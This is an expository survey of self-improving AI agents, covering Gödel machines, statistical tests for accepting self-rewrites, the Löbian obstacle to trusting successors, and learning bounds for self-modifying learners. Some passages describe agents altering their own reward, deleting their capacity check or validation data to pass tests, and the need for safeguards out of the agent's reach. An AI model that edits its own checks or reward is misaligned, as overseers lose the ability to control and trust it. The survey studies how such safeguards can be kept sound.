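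The last limit is that the utility function may omit something the designers wanted. Like a realistic agent, the machine evaluates any rewrite of this function by the current one, so it preserves the designers' mistakes along with their intentions. The machine could also find a proof that justifies altering its own reward, as the chess agent did. Schmidhuber mentions that in an environment that rewards repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

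In practice, the computation needed to find a proof is the first limit, because a machine that never finishes a proof never acts on a false axiom or a bad utility function. Those two limits would become more urgent if proofs took less computation. Schmidhuber argues that we shouldn't worry about unprovable improvements, since humans couldn't do much about them either. But engineers rarely prove that a change is an improvement. They test it, so they can adopt useful changes that a Gödel machine would have to ignore.

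### Attempts to build one

Researchers in Schmidhuber's group have tried to build a Gödel machine, but no complete one is known to exist. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on this in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and Steunebrink described the work as ongoing in a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He said that programmers once used self-modifying code to save memory, then largely abandoned it because it caused so many errors. He hoped that advances in automated reasoning would let the machine work out when and how to change its code.

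*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a proof that its scheme for introspective self-improvement is equivalent to a Gödel machine, so the Gödel machine's optimality theorem applies to it. The theorem covers only changes that come with a certified proof, a requirement most recent systems drop. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), successors such as the Darwin Gödel Machine still modify themselves but rely on measured or learned improvement.

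### Statistical tests in place of proofs

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues accepts a change if the new version performs sufficiently better than the current one in tests. It can therefore adopt many improvements that it could not prove, and it uses samples from the environment in place of some axioms about it. This method still does not correct a badly chosen utility function.

The simplest version runs both programs on the same n tasks and records the difference in score each time. If every difference must lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit for the true average gain:

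lower limit = observed average − (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The agent accepts the change if this limit is above zero. A change that is not an improvement then passes with probability at most δ. For scores between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so b − a is 2. With δ = 0.025, a change with an observed gain of 0.05 passes if the gain was measured on at least 2,952 tasks.

This test requires the agent to fix the number of tasks in advance. If it could look after every task and stop at a good moment, it would have many chances to be fooled. The alternative is an e-value, which works like a bet against the claim that the change is no improvement. The agent starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each comparison by

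1 + λX

where X is the difference in score and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the change is no improvement, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The agent may therefore check its wealth at any time and accept the change when it reaches 1/δ.

For example, suppose each comparison is a clear win (+1) or a clear loss (−1) and λ is 0.2. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version wins 62.5% of the time, its wealth typically reaches 40, the threshold for δ = 0.025, after about 120 comparisons. If the new version wins 55% of the time, it is still better than the old one, but its wealth tends to shrink slightly and will probably fail to reach the threshold.

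### Sharing the error allowance

Wu and colleagues' δ/[k(k + 1)] schedule, described earlier, is only one way to divide the total allowance δ among many changes. The first version of their paper gives round t of B the share

δ / (t · H_B), with H_B = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B

With δ = 0.1 and six rounds, the shares fall from 0.041 in the first round to 0.007 in the last. Since most proposals fail a quick preliminary test, Wu and colleagues suggest counting only those that reach the full test. Proposals that fail the preliminary test then use up none of the allowance.

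They tested this by adding an artificial gain of 4 percentage points to proposals in the full test. Their method accepted the first proposal tested, in round 1, while the schedule that counted every round accepted none. But both schedules give the same allowance in round 1, and the schedule that counted every round did worse because no proposal in its run reached the full test until round 3. A later revision of the paper claims no general advantage for the method.

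The first version also misuses e-values by carrying wealth over from one proposed change to the next. With δ = 0.1, a real improvement might raise the wealth to 12. If the next change loses its first comparison by 0.1 and λ is 1, the wealth falls only to 10.8, which is still above the threshold of 10, so the agent accepts a change with no evidence in its favour. The revision fixes this by starting each test with a wealth of 1 and its own share of the allowance. It uses the earlier schedule, with k counting only the full tests.

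### Experimental results

The revision includes simulations of 40 rounds, each repeated 2,000 times, that compare this shrinking allowance with a constant 0.05 for every test.

| Size of the larger improvements | Allowance | Runs that accepted a non-improvement | Improvements accepted per run | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Constant | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Shrinking | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
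| 0.10 | Constant | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | Shrinking | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

The shrinking allowance reduces final utility only slightly when improvements are large, but by about three quarters when they are small. Nearly all the mistaken changes it prevented would have had no effect. Even with the constant allowance, the agent accepted a harmful change in only 0.05% of runs in these two settings.

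A better test would help only up to a point. With at most 512 comparisons, a change that wins 55% of the time has a 24% chance of passing the first full test and a 5% chance of passing the tenth. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same error allowance could raise these chances above 62% and 15%.

The evidence from real machine learning is weaker. In the first version, the system considered ten changes to the training settings of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures. It accepted one, which raised accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6% over 30 pairs of training runs. If differences could range from −100 to 100 points, Hoeffding's formula with δ = 0.1 would require a gain of more than 39 points, so the certificate must have relied on a much narrower range. The revision puts the gain between matched runs at only 1.5 points. It also no longer counts two other acceptances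 as certified, one on the simpler CIFAR-10 pictures and one in a simulated moon landing.

The system's rejections are more convincing. On ImageNet-100, another image dataset, one change appeared to raise accuracy by 2.9 points in four short training runs but lowered it by 4.0 points in twelve longer ones. The system rejected the change. Any rule that required a better average in the longer runs would have done the same.

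*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies these tests to language-model agents that edit their own harness. The experiments used three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. Over these 900 rounds, the Hoeffding version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three changes, and a version that adjusts for the variance of the scores accepted none. The agents had only 200 validation tasks, and even if a test used all of them, Hoeffding's formula with δ = 0.025 would require a gain of 0.19 from a single change.

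A greedy rule that accepted every apparent gain raised scores by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the Hoeffding version, although 46% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. For these agents, rejecting good changes reduced the gains far more than accepting bad ones did.

Gao and colleagues propose a compromise called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously worse, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. Each accepted change increases the allowance for error in later tests, because one mistake is a smaller share of a larger number of accepted changes. TRUST achieved an average gain of 24.8 points, and only 2.8% of the changes it accepted were not improvements.

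The guarantee behind TRUST is much looser than these results. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues set the limit on the expected share of seriously worse changes at 30%, and counted a change as seriously worse only if it lowered the true score by at least 0.10. Nine changes that each lost 0.09 would lower an agent's score from 0.90 to 0.09 without any of them counting as an error. Wu and colleagues raise the same objection to any rule that tolerates small losses. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same validation tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining its size from data.

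## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

An agent that acts only on proofs, as a Gödel machine does, may want to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future proofs, because they will be about situations that haven't come up yet, so it has to trust the successor's way of reasoning instead. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with stating the Vingean Principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a successor whose decisions the first agent can't predict. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design is content to become, or to build, another agent with the same design.

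Fallenstein and Soares study a simple agent built from a suggester and a verifier. Suppose the agent controls a heater, and its fallback is to leave the heater off. The suggester, which nobody fully trusts, proposes a setting and a proof, in a formal theory T, that the setting is at least as good as the fallback. The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent uses the setting. Otherwise, it leaves the heater off. Anyone who believes what T proves should expect this agent to do at least as well as the fallback.

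To install a new version of itself with a better suggester and the same verifier, the agent would have to prove in T that the new version will also do at least as well as the fallback.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is the following rule:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

A theory can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves. This is surprising because people who use a theory normally assume that conditional for every statement.

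The theorem applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Such a theory meets three conditions:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The theory T also contains sentences that refer to their own provability. The proof uses one such sentence, ψ, which T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, and assumes that T proves □φ → φ.

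1. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ is provable, then □ψ is provable too, by the third condition. Together with step 1, this makes φ provable. So T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. By the first condition it also proves □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent". A consistent theory therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

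### The Löbian obstacle

Let φ(a) mean "setting *a* is at least as good as leaving the heater off", and let T′ be the theory that the successor's verifier uses. The agent tries to approve the successor like this:

1. It reads the successor's code and proves that the successor either leaves the heater off or uses a setting *a* for which T′ proves φ(a).
2. Leaving the heater off is as good as leaving the heater off, so the fallback case is fine.
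3. For the other case, the agent needs to prove that if T′ proves φ(a), then φ(a) is true.
4. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies. T can prove step 3 for every setting only if it already proves that every setting is at least as good as the fallback, including one that burns the building down.

Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard set theory, can't justify the rewrite by this argument, even though its designers used the same argument to justify building the agent.

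The obstacle arises because the agent has to approve proofs it hasn't seen. If it had a particular proof, it could check it. It could also prove that every proof up to a fixed length is trustworthy by going through all of them, but this is impractical even for short proofs, because an alphabet of 64 symbols gives about 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 100 symbols.

Löb's theorem still allows a theory to prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory T_{n+1} consist of T_n plus the axiom that whatever T_n proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another by the same argument. Designers who knew that an agent would rewrite itself at most a thousand times could start with T₁₀₀₀. But each successor must use a weaker theory than the agent that approved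 it, and the starting theory limits the number of rewrites.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a further one. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, and carrying on means acting on later proofs in T. Since the machine can't prove that T is consistent, it can't rule out that its later self will use a contradiction to "prove" some arbitrary proposal, which might be the best one possible. So it can't prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on. A narrow rewrite, such as a faster formula for adding numbers, might escape this problem if the machine could prove that its later choices would be the same with or without the rewrite.

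### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that whatever T itself proves is true does not solve the problem, because Löb's theorem makes the resulting theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also show what goes wrong without mentioning the theorem.

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that waiting still leads to a press. Because it trusts that whatever it proves is true, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button.

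Each decision relies on the next one and needs no other justification. A deadline would fix this case. If the agent had to press by step 10, it could wait until then without harm, but it would have to press at step 10 if it hadn't already.

An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button at once. Here the Löbian obstacle protects the agent from the paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Moser and colleagues describe the two dangers in this line of research as inconsistency, where an agent can approve too much, as in the paradox, and conservatism, where it can reject obviously good successors.

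### Proof-based solutions and their costs

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves that the next one is right about a certain class of statements. The indices go up, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. All the theories are sound, meaning they prove only true statements. An agent using them can't put off pressing the button forever by relying on proofs that it will be pressed, because the conclusion of those proofs would be false.

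The trust covers only statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(ℓ) holds", where a computer can check ψ for any given ℓ. "Up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" can serve as ψ(ℓ) if a computer can simulate the environment. "Somebody eventually presses the button" does not have the required form, because no finite check could refute it.

Fallenstein and Soares fit discounted utility into this form by comparing the options up to various cut-off points. They count everything after the cut-off as perfect for the proposed action and as worthless for the fallback. If the proposed action passes this comparison for every choice of cut-offs, it is at least as good as the fallback overall. This works because discounting gives the distant future little weight.

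Parametric polymorphism, another of Fallenstein's ideas, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory includes a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if κ is above zero and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove "safe for the next κ steps". The first agent can then infer that its successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. If the first agent's own step is also safe, that makes κ safe steps in all, so it can approve the successor.

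The axiom is sound, by induction on κ. It is vacuously true when κ is 0. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1. An outsider can conclude from this that the agents are safe for any number of steps, but the agents themselves can't. The agents' goals must also be ones they can divide into steps.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, without their deductive power ever falling below a set level. The paper calls these constructions clever but of a "nonstandard flavor". It also suggests a simpler arrangement in which the successor may think but not act. The first agent then judges each conclusion as it arrives, so it doesn't have to vouch for all of them in advance. For a self-modifying program,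 this could mean allowing it to rewrite the code that finds ideas but not the code that approves them.

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) changes what the agent has to prove. A program answers whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. Its designers want it to be good, which means that every program in every chain of successors starting with it accepts the chocolate.

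The obvious design accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. This program can't accept a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that every provably good successor is good, and Löb's theorem blocks that. Payor therefore uses a weaker standard, good*. A program is good* if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good*. The new program accepts Y if T proves that Y is good*. To accept a copy of itself, it now has to prove only that

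if T proves that Y is good\*, then T proves that Y is good\*

which is trivial. Anyone who trusts T can still go along the chain, turn each proof into a fact, and conclude that every program takes the chocolate.

The program itself can't reach that conclusion. It can prove only that a proof will exist whenever it or a later program accepts a successor. It also rejects some harmless successors, such as a program that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. To accept that program, it would need to prove that whatever is provably provable is provable, which Löb's theorem again prevents. Payor calls the method brittle and says the idea is not new.

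### Replacing proof with probability

An agent that assigns probabilities might trust its successor without being certain that the successor is right. Self-reference still leads to a contradiction if the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the statement "the agent gives G a probability below 0.5". If the agent gives G a probability below 0.5, G is true, so the agent should raise the probability to 1. If the probability is 0.5 or more, G is false, so the agent should lower it to 0.

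Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) avoid the contradiction by making the agent's knowledge of itself very slightly vague. Where P is the agent's probability, they require that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The agent can then give G a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 0.5, but it is uncertain whether the probability is below 0.5. Demski and colleagues note that no practical computer could run this system. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the system is also subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems, so replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't make an agent's trust in itself well founded.

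Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to prove or refute them. A logical inductor revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. A computer can run the method, but not efficiently enough for practical use. The probabilities can be thought of as market prices for bets on the statements. The main condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

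This condition leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor keeps pricing statements at 0.6 although its own later price predictably rises above 0.9. A trader could buy at 0.6, sell at 0.9 and gain 0.3 each time. If this went on forever, the profits would be unlimited, so the inductor has to stop making the mistake. Roughly, if P_n is the inductor's probability now and P_m its probability at a later time,

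P_n(φ given that P_m(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, an inductor that gives a claim about a distant digit of π a probability of 0.5 should raise this to about 0.9 or more on learning that its later self gives over 0.9. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, which avoids trouble with statements like G.

The result differs from what Löb's theorem forbids in two ways. The inductor trusts its later self's probabilities without having to treat them as proofs, and it does so only in the long run. Payor points out in a comment on his own post that the guarantee allows a finite amount of distortion. The guarantee is therefore of little use if the distortion affects the one decision that matters.

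An agent can also trust a later self's beliefs without trusting its choices. To evaluate a choice, an agent needs to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently, but a bet on the outcome of an action it never takes will never pay out.

### Tiling theorems for agents that maximise utility

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent that trusts its later self in this sense has no reason to rewrite it.

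They use a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging to show that ordinary agents can fail this test. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that reasons from where it now stands will refuse. If that agent can rewrite itself before the flip, it has a reason to become one that pays. (Everitt and colleagues' theorem on realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because the predictor responds to the agent's policy as well as to its actions.)

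Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for two versions of UDT and describe these results as mathematical sketches.

UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at once. The theorem assumes only that utility depends on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy then produces the same behavior without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this isn't really trust, because the agent makes a single decision that covers everything and never has to rely on a later decision it can't predict.

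UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, which is closer to what a real agent would have to do, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its other choice will be red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth only 0.2 × $10 = $2. Pressing green now and rewriting itself to press green next time would be worth $10, so it would rewrite itself if it could.

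The main theorem shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a rewrite, given five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further rewrite |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth the same as appearing to do so and then giving that response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | When the agent knows only that its other response will be the one from the best pair, it expects at least the value of that pair |
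| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose |

The proof uses these assumptions in turn. A rewrite is worth the same as some pair of responses, one that the agent makes now and one that it forces. No pair is worth more than the best pair. The agent expects its other choice to belong to the best pair even without forcing it, so forcing it gains nothing. The two-button agent violates the Action Coordination assumption because red looks best by itself, but green belongs to the best pair.

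This proof does not require the agent to predict its other choice, and Löb's theorem doesn't block it. But Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax almost breaks the Vingean Principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also call the limits on rewriting severe. An agent that replaced its whole program would change its response to many observations at once, which the proof excludes. The model also assumes that every rewrite works as intended.

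*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and unsigned manuscript, claims to weaken the most demanding assumption. It uses a simple extension of the original proof to show that if the agent undervalues its other choice by at most ε, no rewrite can look better by more than ε. It then argues that an agent facing the same choices repeatedly can learn their values, so that the average error falls to zero.

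The second part is weaker than it seems. In each round, the learning agent picks both responses together from one table of estimates, so it no longer has to rely on a separate decision, which was the difficulty that made UDT 1.0 interesting. An average that falls to zero also allows occasional failures. An agent that wanted a disastrous rewrite in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would want one only seven times in the first million rounds, but a single permanent rewrite could end the series.

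Demski's current work returns to logical induction and to agents that update on what they observe. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the human inductor should trust the AI one.

### Agents that don't use proofs

One objection is that real agents don't act on proofs. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues accepts a successor because it did better in tests, and a language-model agent may edit its instructions without any formal check. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent either of these. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also avoids the problem in its own model of self-improvement, which requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact self-verification.

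Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it suits reasoning about a successor's source code. They think an agent that wants to be extremely confident about that code will probably use formal logic. They also expect related problems in systems that don't use proofs, and cite the procrastination paradox in Christiano's probabilistic system as an example.

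The obstacle extends beyond theorem provers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In the case of knowledge, let L be the statement "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, then L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know L, which makes L true. But an ideal reasoner can prove L by this same argument, and it knows whatever it can prove, so it does know L. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the contradiction.

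These are still ideal reasoners with perfect certainty. The reply shows that ordinary agents face a similar question, but not that they face a similar impossibility. *Embedded Agency* describes the general question as how an agent can make sure that a successor much more intelligent than itself will reliably pursue the agent's goals. Testing doesn't answer this completely, because the successor will meet situations that the tests didn't cover and may approve further successors by its own judgement. But logic doesn't prevent an agent from being 99% confident in that judgement, and this may be enough for a single rewrite.

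The difficulty returns with long chains of successors, because small chances of failure add up. An agent that cares about the hundredth generation needs much more than 99% confidence in each step, and statistical tests need a lot of data to provide it. Proof is then more attractive, but it faces the Löbian obstacle.

The procrastination paradox requires far less mathematics to explain. An OpenClaw agent could end a session by writing "back up the files next time" in its notes, because it trusts its next session to do it. If every later session reasons the same way, the files never get backed up.

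## Can a learner that rewrites itself still generalise from limited data?

An agent can test a rewrite of itself on only a limited number of cases, and the new version will face cases that were not tested. Statistical learning theory studies when success on a sample carries over to new cases. Its standard results assume that the learner picks from a fixed set of possible rules, but a self-modifying learner can add to that set.

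### Risk and flexibility

Suppose a program reads a machine's temperature and predicts whether the machine will fail within the hour.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | The set of classifiers the learner can choose from | Every rule of the form "failure above k degrees" |
| True risk, R(h) | The probability that classifier h is wrong about a new case | 0.12 |
| Training risk | Its error rate on the examples used to choose it | 3 wrong out of 50, or 0.06 |
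| Validation risk | Its error rate on separate examples kept for testing | 70 wrong out of 500, or 0.14 |

The goal is a low true risk, but the learner can measure only the other two. The training risk is usually lower than the true risk, because the learner chose its classifier to fit the training examples.

The size of this bias depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of points if, however we label the points, it contains a classifier that gives those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of rules of the form "failure above k degrees" has a VC dimension of 1, because its rules can label any single temperature either way but can't predict failure at 60 degrees and safety at 80.

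A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some number of examples, m(ε, δ), is enough for a learner to come within ε of the lowest true risk in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning is distribution-free if the same number is enough for every probability distribution over the cases. For yes-or-no classifiers, distribution-free learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

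Suppose the program can choose any polynomial in the temperature of degree at most d, and predicts failure when that polynomial is positive. This class of rules has a VC dimension of d + 1. Such a polynomial can take any chosen values at d + 1 temperatures, so the class can produce every labelling of them. But it can change sign at most d times, so no rule in the class can produce alternating labels on d + 2 temperatures.

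Suppose the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, but failures occur at random with probability 0.5 at every temperature. With 20 examples at different temperatures, a degree of 19 is always enough to bring the training risk to 0, while the true risk stays at 0.5. With 1,001 examples, the labels change about 500 times along the temperature scale, so the agent needs a degree of about 500 to fit them all. The agent can therefore keep rewriting itself as data arrive without ever predicting better than chance.

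### Five parts of a learner

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask which self-modifications preserve the ability to learn. They divide the learner's state into five parts, (A, H, Z, F, M), which they call axes.

| Axis | What it covers | Example of an edit | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, A | Update rules, step sizes, when to stop | Fit the polynomial in smaller steps | Can't rescue a class with infinite VC dimension |
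| Representational, H | The hypothesis class | Raise the degree from 3 to 4 | Can make the VC dimension grow without limit |
| Architectural, Z | Wiring and flow of information | Feed one polynomial's output into another | Depends on the hypothesis class it produces |
| Substrate, F | The computing machinery and its memory | Move to a chip with less memory | None, unless the new machine can compute less or adds new classifiers |
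| Metacognitive, M | The choice and approval of edits | Require a validation test | Can keep the other edits within safe limits |

In the common form, the first four belong to the parameters p, and M contains the acceptance rule inside S.

The substrate can limit what a learner can learn even if the hypothesis class is simple. Rules of the form "failure above k" have a VC dimension of 1, but there are infinitely many of them if k can be any whole number. A device with N possible memory states can produce at most N different classifiers, which is too few to approximate every rule under every distribution.

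For the algorithmic axis, Wang and colleagues also limit the expected gap between true risk and training risk. If M_T is the sum of all the step sizes the learner has used and m is the number of training examples, the gap is at most

(2LG/m) · M_T · e^{βM_T}

where L, G and β describe how sharply the loss can change. An earlier version of the paper left out the exponential factor. With β = 1, doubling M_T from 2 to 4 multiplies the corrected bound by about 15 instead of 2. The proof also assumes that replacing one training example would not change the schedule of step sizes. This excludes learners like the tracking agent, which changes its rate in response to its errors.

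Wang and colleagues analyse one axis at a time, but edits to different axes can multiply each other's effects. If one edit allows polynomials of degree 5 and another makes their inputs polynomials of degree 4, the result can have degree 20. Limits on each part are therefore enough only if they also limit the combination.

### The reachable envelope

In this model, the agent makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit raises its utility immediately, a short-sighted version of the Gödel machine's rule. Some hypothesis classes are reachable through a series of such edits and others are not. The reachable envelope is the set of all classifiers that belong to at least one reachable class:

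G = the union of all reachable classes H′

Wang and colleagues prove that distribution-free learning over the envelope is possible if and only if G has a finite VC dimension.

For the "if" direction, suppose the VC dimension is at most K. A standard theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training risk of *every* classifier in G is within ε of its true risk, where

ε = c · √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / m )

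and c is a constant. Let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest training risk, R_S, and h\* the one with the lowest true risk. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ R_S(h\*) + ε ≤ R(h\*) + 2ε

More examples make ε as small as we like, so the learner can come as close to the best classifier as it wants.

For the "only if" direction, suppose the VC dimension is infinite and take any sample size m. The envelope shatters some set of 2m points. Make these points equally likely and label each with a coin flip. The learner sees at most m of them and gets each of the others wrong with probability ½, so its expected risk is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. But some classifier in the envelope labels all the points correctly, whatever the coin flips. So no m is enough for every task.

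The hard task in this argument changes with m. A target of degree 5 does not get harder as the agent's options grow, and a cautious learner that moved to a higher degree only on strong evidence would eventually find it. Such a learner can still learn, but no number of examples known in advance would be enough for every task.

The earlier version of the paper put the limit on each reachable class separately instead of on their union, which is not enough to guarantee generalisation. Suppose an agent holds one polynomial at a time and swaps it for another with each edit. Each class then contains one classifier and has a VC dimension of 0, but the union may contain every polynomial.

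Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will cross the boundary. They assume that the agent always has an edit available that raises the VC dimension by at least 1 without worsening the fit, and that its utility includes a bonus for capacity. Each such edit then raises utility, so the agent keeps making them. Few designers would include that bonus on purpose. Without it, an agent with a fixed set of examples stops editing once it fits them perfectly, though noisy new examples can make it start again, as in the coin-flip case.

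### The Two-Gate rule

To keep the agent on the safe side, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two tests, called Two-Gate:

- **Validation:** the new classifier's validation risk must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε_V + τ.
- **Capacity:** every classifier in the new class must belong to a reference family with a VC dimension of at most K. The designers fix this family before anyone looks at the validation data.

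Here ε_V is the largest likely difference between true and validation risk in the reference family, and τ is a margin for real improvement. Validation may overstate the old classifier's risk and understate the new one's, each by up to ε_V. After subtracting both errors, the fall in true risk is still at least τ.

The rule also guarantees, up to logarithmic factors, that the final classifier's true risk is within about √((K + ln(1/δ))/m) of the best in its final class. The earlier version gave this guarantee relative to the best classifier in the whole reference family, but that can fail if the agent stops editing too soon. If it stops at degree 1, its classifier's risk will be close to that of the best degree-1 classifier, but a much better classifier of degree 5 may exist.

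Suppose K is 20, there are 10,000 validation examples, the required confidence is 0.95, τ is 0.01 and the bound's constant is 1. Then

ε_V = √( (20 + ln 20) / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.048

and an edit must cut validation risk by 2 × 0.048 + 0.01 ≈ 0.106. To reduce this to 0.02, the agent would need about 920,000 validation examples.

Wang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of accepted edits by dividing the possible fall in true risk by τ. If true risk can fall only from 0.30 to 0.10, the limit is 20 edits. The validation test allows at most two. Validation risk can start no higher than 0.348 and end no lower than 0.052, a fall of at most 0.296, and each accepted edit must lower it by at least 0.106.

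In return, it can use the same validation set for any number of edits, because the bound covers every classifier in the reference family at once. For a single comparison chosen in advance, the Hoeffding test used by the Statistical Gödel Machine would require a fall of only about 0.024. But each further test would need its own share of the error allowance, and the agent couldn't safely use earlier results to design edits that it then tested on the same data.

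In an experiment from the earlier version, a learner that kept expanding its hypothesis class ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that used Two-Gate. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the capacity limit, since a validation test alone might also have stopped the first learner from expanding.

### Protecting the gate

The rule works only if the agent can't change it. Suppose an edit raises the degree from 1 to 3, which cuts validation risk by 0.15, and also deletes the capacity test. The edit passes because both tests check only the classifiers. The agent can then move to a degree of 500. For a class that flexible, validation risk would have to fall by about 0.46 to give the same guarantee, but the agent still requires a drop of only 0.106.

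The revised version of the paper therefore requires either that M can't change or that every edit to M keeps the learner inside the same reference family. The second option needs a checker to enforce it, and if the agent can edit that checker, another checker is needed to guard it. This regress ends only if something is out of the agent's reach, such as a separate program, protected hardware or a person who approves edits. The agent must also be unable to alter the validation data, since it could otherwise pass the test by deleting the examples it gets wrong.

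A permanent cap of 20 that the agent cannot change would stop it from using a richer class when it had enough data to justify one. Wang and colleagues let the cap K(m) grow with the number of examples. This gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data, but no single guarantee that covers all amounts. The agent must not be able to change the schedule for K(m) either.

### Changing data, large networks and goals

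All these guarantees assume that training, validation and future cases come independently from one fixed distribution. An agent's success can change that distribution. If the failure predictor works, the machine's owner may run it at lower temperatures, and the agent will then see cases that were rare in its validation set. Suppose an edit lowers risk by 0.12 on the old cases but raises it by 0.20 on the new ones. Once the new cases make up half of the total, the edit raises overall risk by 0.04, even though it correctly passed the validation test. Wang and colleagues accept that a changing distribution would require different statistical tools.

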